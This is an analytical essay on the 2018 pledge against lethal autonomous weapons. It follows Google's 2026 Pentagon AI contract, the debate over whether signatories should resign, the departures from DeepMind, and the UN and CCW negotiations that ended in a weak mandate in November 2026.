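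Google presented the agreement as consistent with its earlier commitments. A spokesperson told Axios that the company remained committed to the "consensus" against domestic mass surveillance and autonomous weapons "without appropriate human oversight", a qualification that also appears in the contract. In a statement published in the Washington Examiner's *Google agrees to deal with Pentagon for AI usage in classified projects* (2026), Google said it was proud to be one of many AI and cloud companies supporting national security.

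### Whether a signatory could stay at Google

Turner argues that the agreement obliged signatories to leave. Their company was building the best AI it could and supplying it to a military that wanted lethal autonomous weapons, and it had given up its power to restrict how the military used that AI. He concludes that anyone who stayed and kept improving the AI was giving the support that the pledge forbids. In Turner's view, a signatory in that position could honestly do one of three things, which were to explain how staying is consistent with the pledge, say that they no longer hold it and why, or quit.

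Turner is the only source for parts of his story. He says that he had lunch with Dean on 17 March, hoping Dean would threaten to resign, and that he sent Hassabis a 25-page proposal for binding contract terms and a review body. Hassabis passed it to senior policy staff, who never gave Turner their verdict. Turner also guesses that Dean made no threat, since otherwise the contract would contain at least one binding term. That inference is shaky, because Dean might have made the threat and still won no binding terms. The Pentagon had said it would deal only with companies that accepted any lawful use. Turner's argument about the pledge doesn't depend on any of this, only on the text that people signed and the reported terms of the contract.

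By Turner's account, Hassabis and his co-founder Shane Legg had taken none of the three courses when Turner published it in July. Hassabis came closest to an answer in an interview after the 2025 revision, when he said that "nothing's changed about our principles". This is hard to accept, because although Google also weighed benefits against risks in 2018, its list of things it would not do regardless of the result included weapons at that time. According to Turner, Hassabis has also said that Google needs to work with governments so that democratic values prevail, but in neither remark did he address his personal promise.

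A defender of Google could say that a company does not support a particular use of its general model just by selling the model without forbidding that use, any more than a truck maker supports every raid in which an army drives its trucks. Nobody has shown publicly that Gemini runs a lethal autonomous weapon, and a language model seems better suited to drawing up a list of targets for an officer to approve. That use falls outside the pledge under the definition in FLI's press release.

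Turner replies that the contract only keeps the signatory from knowing, and that "a blindfold does not absolve responsibility". The comparison with trucks also fails, because few truck makers watch a customer punish a rival for refusing to permit one use and then sign a contract without that restriction. Google's duty to help change the safety settings looks more like a continuing service than a sale. The earlier contracts of July 2025 went further, because Google and the other three companies agreed in them to build prototypes for uses that ranged from logistics to "warfighting". Biddle (2026) obtained over 400 pages of these documents for *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*. They do not include Google's classified agreement, but they make it hard to see the company as selling the same product to everyone.

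It matters most here that the pledge does not define "support". An engineer who writes the targeting code for an autonomous drone plainly breaks the promise. DeepMind as an organisation comes close to breaking it, because it develops the model and its parent accepted terms that leave its use open. A Google engineer who signed in 2018 and works on maps contributes only by helping to keep the company profitable, and if that counted as support, paying American taxes would count too. Turner's charge is against the senior people behind Gemini, and it is persuasive in their case, though evidence of an actual weapon would strengthen it.

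Another defence of staying is that an insider can prevent worse things. Hassabis told his biographer that he had given up on formal safeguards in favour of "real trust" and a seat "at the table" when a safety issue arises. Some evidence suggests that insiders at Google can stop a project. The company had advanced in a $100 million Pentagon contest to build technology for commanding swarms of autonomous drones by voice, but it withdrew on 11 February 2026. Google cited a lack of "resourcing", but records seen by Bloomberg show that the decision followed an internal ethics review, according to The Next Web.

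The withdrawal is the best-documented case of restraint at Google in this period, but the pledge may not have required it. A commander who steers a swarm by saying "left" has not necessarily let it choose whom to kill. Two and a half months later, Google accepted terms under which the Pentagon could use Gemini for much the same purpose without Google being able to see that use.

Turner answers the argument about influence by asking "What steering?", given that the classified contract contains no binding concession. He admits that Hassabis may have averted something worse, though no outsider can check this. The defence has a deeper weakness. The signatories promised to have no part in autonomous weapons, not to reduce their number by whatever means worked best. Someone who stays to limit the damage may be acting well, but is giving a reason to set the promise aside.

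Much the same applies to the claim that democracies need the technology. Amodei believes this as firmly as Hassabis does and still refused the Pentagon's terms, so the belief does not by itself justify accepting them. One could add that elected governments, rather than companies, should decide how armies fight. Amodei concedes that too, and it is probably the best argument for "all lawful use" terms. Yet the pledge makes no exception for democracies. A signatory who has since changed his mind could take Turner's second course and say so.

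### Who left and who stayed

Google's employees had less power to resist than in 2018. *UK-based Google DeepMind workers vote to unionize over military AI contracts* (Nolan, 2026) reports that current and former staff said layoffs and cost-cutting had weakened their bargaining position. One woman told Fortune (2026) that it had become harder to organise inside the company. In early May, DeepMind workers in Britain asked Google to recognise two unions. They wanted Google to restore the old weapons exclusion, create an independent ethics body, and give individuals the right to refuse work on moral grounds. The Communication Workers Union said 98 per cent of its members at DeepMind who voted had backed the bid. Google replied that there had been no vote among the staff as a whole.

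A few people resigned. Turner left on 9 June without another job. A Google director also quit over the contracts that month, complaining that management had "lost its moral compass" (Collins, 2026, *'Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass'*). In October Sofia Liguori, a research engineer who had joined DeepMind in 2023 to work on electricity grids, resigned over Google's military contracts with the United States and Israel. She had stopped working the day after the April agreement became public, using sick leave and holiday. *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (Biddle, 2026) quotes a letter to her colleagues in which she called the race to deploy AI agents "a net evil". Her objection is much broader than the pledge's and would apply even if a human approved every strike.

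Dean left in early August. He and three prominent colleagues founded Discovery Loop, a public benefit corporation, whose charter commits it to a social purpose as well as profit. Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* reported that Google would invest in the new company and supply its computing. Dean told the New York Times that outside a public company he could make decisions that were not purely in the company's financial interest. He did not publicly blame the Pentagon agreement for his departure, and no other public evidence connects the two.

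Turner added a note to his essay saying that Dean had now honoured his pledge, whatever the motive. That is generous, because if the pledge forbade working on Gemini after 27 April, Dean broke it for over three months, and if it did not, he had no need to leave in order to keep it. His departure ended his direct work on Google's models. But he gave no reason connected with weapons, so it put little pressure on Google and did not clarify for other signatories what they had promised. Hassabis stepped down as DeepMind's chief executive at the same time but stayed on as its chairman, and became chief scientist of Google's parent company, Alphabet.

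### Signatories outside Google

Elon Musk, unlike Dean, cannot say that somebody else signed the contract, because he founded and controls xAI. The company took one of the four Pentagon contracts in July 2025 and later agreed to supply models for classified use. The pledge binds Musk and not xAI, but an owner who lets his company supply a model for any lawful purpose is responsible for that choice. As with Gemini, there is no proof that anyone has put the model into a weapon that attacks people without a human decision.

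Mustafa Suleyman, another DeepMind co-founder, joined Microsoft in 2024 to lead its AI division. Like Dean before August, Suleyman is a senior executive at a company that he does not control and that never signed the pledge. Nolan lists Microsoft among the companies that have accepted terms similar to Google's. Turner notes that Microsoft, unlike Google, also filed a court brief supporting Anthropic. So a company can object to the Pentagon's treatment of a rival while accepting much the same terms.

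Turner is almost as critical of academics who had campaigned against the weapons. He says that at a conference in Paris in February, Stuart Russell called the Pentagon's threats an "extortion racket" on stage and agreed to seek a statement from the association hosting the conference, but the statement never appeared. Yoshua Bengio's office told Turner that Bengio would not make a statement. Only Turner has given this account. Even if it is complete, neither man broke the pledge, because it requires signatories to stay out of the weapons business but does not require them to speak up when others enter it.

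## How governments answered the call for a law

On the day the pledge was announced, Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who had written a book on autonomous weapons, told The Verge that it was unlikely to affect international policy (reproduced in MacSurfer, 2018). He thought most governments already agreed that nobody should develop AI systems that target individuals, while at least 30 countries had defensive weapons that shoot down rockets and missiles under human supervision. The debate was about the weapons between these two cases, and he found the press release "somewhat ambiguous" on them. He also saw a lack of "sustained engagement" by AI researchers in explaining their worries to policymakers. A month later, *Why AI researchers shouldn’t turn their backs on the military* (Knight, 2018) reported his view that researchers who want change must do more than opt out.

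The signatories hoped their pledge would encourage lawmakers to reach an international agreement, according to the Future of Life Institute. By Human Rights Watch's count, 26 states already wanted a pre-emptive ban by July 2018, and more than 100 had called for some kind of legally binding instrument.

### Resolutions, principles and an American directive

The European Parliament reacted first. On 12 September 2018, eight weeks after the pledge was announced in Stockholm, its members voted by 566 to 47, with 73 abstentions, to urge EU governments to work towards negotiations on a legally binding ban on weapons that lack meaningful human control over selecting and attacking targets. In the preamble, they listed the pledge among the documents they had considered, as a letter from 240 tech organisations and 3,089 individuals, along with the open letters of 2015 and 2017. The resolution was not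 binding, because EU governments decide their own defence policies.

In November 2019 the parties to the CCW endorsed 11 guiding principles, which are also non-binding. One is that humans must retain responsibility for decisions on the use of weapons, because "accountability cannot be transferred to machines". Another is that humans and machines may interact in various ways and at various stages of a weapon's life. A machine may therefore pick the target, as long as a person remains answerable and was involved enough at an earlier stage, such as design or launch. This fits the answerability reading of the no-delegation principle but neither of the stricter ones. Reaching Critical Will's *Russia and US continue to block concrete measures* blames the minimal outcome of the expert talks in this period on the two governments' objections to naming human control as a critical issue.

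The United States already had its own standard, Pentagon Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. It requires autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It bans no class of weapon, but senior officials must review many new systems before development and again before fielding. The appropriate level of judgment depends on the weapon and the situation, and does not always require a person at the controls. A commander who studies a valley and then sends in a munition for two hours could well meet the standard. In June 2026 President Trump ordered an update of the directive within 90 days, but the government had not published one by late September, according to InternetUA's *Росія і США спільно саботують конвенцію щодо військового ШІ* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of a Washington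 Post investigation.

Meanwhile, states tired of the consensus rule in Geneva took the subject to the UN General Assembly, which decides by majority. Its First Committee, where all member states discuss disarmament, has voted on a resolution every autumn since 2023.

| Year | For | Against | Abstaining | Who voted against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 164 | 5 | 8 | Belarus, India, Mali, Niger, Russia |
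| 2024 | 161 | 3 | 13 | Belarus, North Korea, Russia |
| 2025 | 156 | 5 | 8 | Belarus, Israel, North Korea, Russia, United States |
| 2026 | 163 | 5 | 9 | Belarus, Israel, North Korea, Russia, United States |

In the first resolution, states asked the Secretary-General to collect governments' views. During the debate on it, Egypt's delegate said that an algorithm must not be in full control of decisions to kill. This is close to the pledge's principle, though "full" leaves room for a good deal of delegation. The 2024 resolution led to consultations in New York. In the 2026 text, adopted by the committee on 29 October, states called on the CCW's parties to proceed to negotiations. The resolutions are only recommendations, but the votes on them show a change in American policy. The United States voted in favour in 2023 and 2024 and against in 2025 and 2026.

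UN Secretary-General António Guterres had set 2026 as his deadline for a ban, and he renewed his call for one that July. The Irish Times' *UN and Red Cross call for urgent rules on autonomous weapons* (2026) reported that the UN and the Red Cross jointly appealed for rules in August, and that the Red Cross president, Mirjana Spoljaric, called for a legally binding instrument.

### The text that the experts agreed

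The CCW's expert group had a mandate to work on "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature" (United Nations, 2025), meaning building blocks for a text that might or might not become a treaty. After 30 days of formal meetings since 2024, the group adopted these elements by consensus on 4 September 2026.

The current draft begins by defining a lethal autonomous weapon system as a combination of weapons and technology that can identify, select and engage a target, with loss of life, "without intervention by a human being operating the system". Aurel Sari, in EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), calls the definition a mixed success. Earlier drafts required the parts to be "functionally integrated", but now they only need to operate together. A distant sensor that can feed data to the weapon might therefore count as part of it and need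 its own legal review.

The definition excludes attacks in which the person planning or carrying them out chooses both the specific target and the time, according to 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず* (2026), a Japanese report that draws on the official documents. The definition therefore covers the munition over the valley. It probably also covers a drone sent to hunt one known truck, because the sender chooses the truck but not the time of the attack.

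The experts want states to use such weapons under a responsible human chain of command, to put suitable limits on target types, area, duration and scale, and to be able to switch the weapons off where feasible. They did not propose a ban, but they again ruled out passing responsibility to a machine. The group's chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, said that the text also requires control and human judgement to ensure compliance with the law.

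The text does not include the principle that a machine should never decide to kill. If the negotiators had accepted it, they would have had no reason to define weapons that choose their own targets and then set conditions for using them. They treat human control as a means of complying with the laws of war, whereas the pledge's signatories want a human to make the decision even where a machine would comply with those laws better.

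The December 2025 draft, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), had gone further. Under it, states were to provide "context-appropriate human judgement and control", pay due regard to ethical considerations, and restrict the weapons to military objects. Its outright prohibitions mostly covered weapons and attacks that the laws of war already forbid.

On the last day of the September session, American and Russian diplomats spent about 15 hours rewriting the text behind closed doors, with around ten lawyers on each side. According to InternetUA's summary, they removed the ethical considerations and a requirement that the systems work predictably and reliably. IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026) reported from the same investigation that they also forced out a requirement that humans review targets selected by AI, which was the clause closest to the approval reading.

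The Washington Post relied on documents and three people familiar with the talks, but on-the-record statements support its broad account. In an automatic transcript of the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, Austria's delegate regrets "important paragraphs deleted" and fundamental changes that a few delegations introduced at the last minute. The Red Cross noted that a ban on unpredictable autonomous weapons was left out despite broad support.

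### The Review Conference

The CCW's parties met in Geneva on 16 November 2026 to decide what to do with these elements. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama wanted 25 days of negotiations in 2027 and a draft protocol, a binding addition to the convention, by the end of that year. A second proposal, with a deadline of 2028, drew wider support. By midweek, Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states in favour of a legally binding instrument (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*). The Guardian put the number pushing for new law at more than 100, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026).

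The United States proposed a non-binding document, with a first version by the end of 2029. It argued that states could revise such a document as technology changed and apply it without waiting for ratification. It also argued that autonomy used well could reduce the danger to civilians, and that nobody had shown a need for new legal limits. Russia had told the preparatory meeting in September that it saw no convincing argument for additional restrictions. It agreed that human control was important, but wanted each state to decide what form that control should take.

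Russia blocked the agenda on the Monday, and the talks deteriorated from there. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes the bargaining draft by draft. Løvold works for Lex International, a group that campaigns for a treaty, and the account is plainly sympathetic to that cause, but it is detailed. By Friday afternoon the majority's protocol had become a "framework protocol", a term nobody could quite explain. During the night it was weakened to an instrument with "binding and non-binding elements". At about two in the morning the text on the screen was a mandate to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions". By half past three "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the mention of prohibitions and restrictions had been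 removed.

The majority gave way because any one of the 128 parties can block an agreement, as the Associated Press explained in ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). States that had won a vote in New York by 163 to 5 three weeks earlier had to choose between accepting Russia's wording and leaving without a mandate.

Under the mandate they adopted, the expert group is to draft an instrument by consensus, with its legal status still undecided. It should set out how the laws of war apply to these weapons and how states should implement those laws. The group meets for ten days a year, starting on 1 March 2027, and reports to the parties' meeting in 2028. Its report must recommend whether to adopt the instrument as a binding protocol, according to 日本時事新聞, which cites the final document.

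This is some progress, because the group previously had only to assemble elements and now has to write the whole text. The Swiss foreign ministry, whose ambassador chaired the conference, called the mandate "a significant step forward" (quoted in Ziegler, *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*, 2026). But Russia and the United States can each veto a binding protocol in 2028 as easily as in 2026. Tegmark complained that states had agreed "to just talk about the issue, for the 14th year", and the Future of Life Institute demanded in *Negotiations on Slaughterbots conclude with frustration* (2026) that states take the matter elsewhere. A treaty made outside the CCW would not need Russia's consent, but neither it nor a CCW protocol would bind Russia unless Russia joined.

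### Weapons already in use

Armies kept buying systems with autonomous functions while diplomats argued over wording. The evidence is solid for the defensive guns and missiles that Scharre mentioned and for munitions such as the Harpy, and it is good for software that proposes targets. InternetUA, again citing the Washington Post, reports that the US military used Anthropic's chatbot to identify nearly 1,000 targets in the first day of its war with Iran. Even if an officer approved each strike, that pace raises doubts about how much judgment the officers exercised.

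Reports of machines that find and attack people on their own are harder to assess. In 2021 a UN panel of experts wrote that forces in Libya had used the Kargu-2, a Turkish drone, against retreating fighters in 2020. The drone can attack without a data link to its operator, but the panel did not establish that it had killed anyone while operating that way.

More recent cases come from Ukraine. Asser Institute's *AI Is killing autonomously. Time for new rules* (2026) summarises an essay by its researcher León Castellanos-Jankiewicz, who describes a swarm of ten drones that killed at least two combatants near Bakhmut about two years earlier. According to the Ukrainian drone maker Alexander Kokhanovskyy, AI identified the targets: "We just launch it and we know everything will be dead". If that is accurate, a person chose an area and the machines chose whom to kill in it, which the pledge's signatories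 promised to take no part in. But Kokhanovskyy has a commercial reason to advertise what his drones can do.

The institute also mentions a Russian drone, steered by an Nvidia chip, that killed three civilians in Zaporizhzhia in July. Such a chip means the drone could process images on board, but a human may still have picked the target, and drone wreckage rarely reveals whether one did. Activists told the Associated Press that drones able to strike independently had been used in select instances but had not been widely deployed. Activists have every reason to stress the danger, so their caution on this point is somewhat more credible.

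### What the pledge contributed

The preamble to the European Parliament's September 2018 resolution is the clearest official acknowledgment of the pledge. It proves that legislators knew about the pledge, but not that the pledge changed their votes. The Parliament had already called for a ban on fully autonomous weapons in a 2014 resolution on armed drones, and the 2018 preamble also cited two earlier open letters. The Parliament would very probably have adopted much the same resolution without the pledge.

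The Martens clause, an old provision of the laws of war, offers a better case for the pledge's influence. Under the clause, people remain protected by "the principles of humanity" and "the dictates of public conscience" where no treaty covers a question, and the CCW draft of December 2025 repeats the formula. Applying it requires evidence of what the public conscience dictates. Human Rights Watch argues that open letters and expert statements reflect that conscience even better than surveys do, since experts have considered the issue in more depth. By that argument, the pledge is better evidence than the earlier letters because its signatories gave up something themselves. Diplomats who want a ban can also point out that the people best able to build the weapons refuse to.

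The pledge's influence is hard to isolate because so many others were pushing in the same direction. Stop Killer Robots had campaigned since 2013, and Heyns had put the moral objection before the UN that same year. The 26 states that wanted a ban in July 2018 had reached that view before the pledge existed. The Red Cross proposed rules that negotiators could write into a treaty, which the pledge had not done. These would ban unpredictable autonomous weapons and those aimed at people, and restrict the rest. Delegates in Geneva argued over those proposals. FLI was also lobbying there in November 2026, but that shows the reach of a well-funded organisation more than the effect of the pledge.

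There is also little sign that the pledge won over new governments. The number ready to negotiate on the basis of the experts' draft did grow from 42 to over 70 between 2025 and 2026, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026), but this was seven years after Stockholm and followed a joint statement that Brazil had organised around the draft. More than 100 states supported a binding instrument of some kind in 2018, and about 100 did during the Review Conference. The second figure covers a single meeting, so the two are not strictly comparable, but there is no sign of a surge.

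The governments that mattered most either moved away from a law or did not move at all. Russia opposed new restrictions throughout. The United States, where many of the best-known signatories work, turned against even the General Assembly's resolutions in 2025. The American phrase about "appropriate" human judgement, which dates from 2012, is more widely used than the pledge's "never". Close variants appear in the CCW draft of December 2025 and in Google's contract with the Pentagon.

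Scharre's forecast about policy has therefore held up well, and so has his complaint about the middle ground, which occupied the CCW's experts for most of the following eight years. He was less accurate in saying that governments already agreed about weapons that target individuals. Many do, but the agreed text omits the Red Cross's proposal to ban autonomous weapons aimed at people. His remark about engagement was a little unfair to researchers such as Russell, who had addressed the CCW's delegates in 2015, and Walsh, who had spent years organising letters to them. It was fairer to the thousands of others, whose only commitment under the pledge was to stay out of the work.
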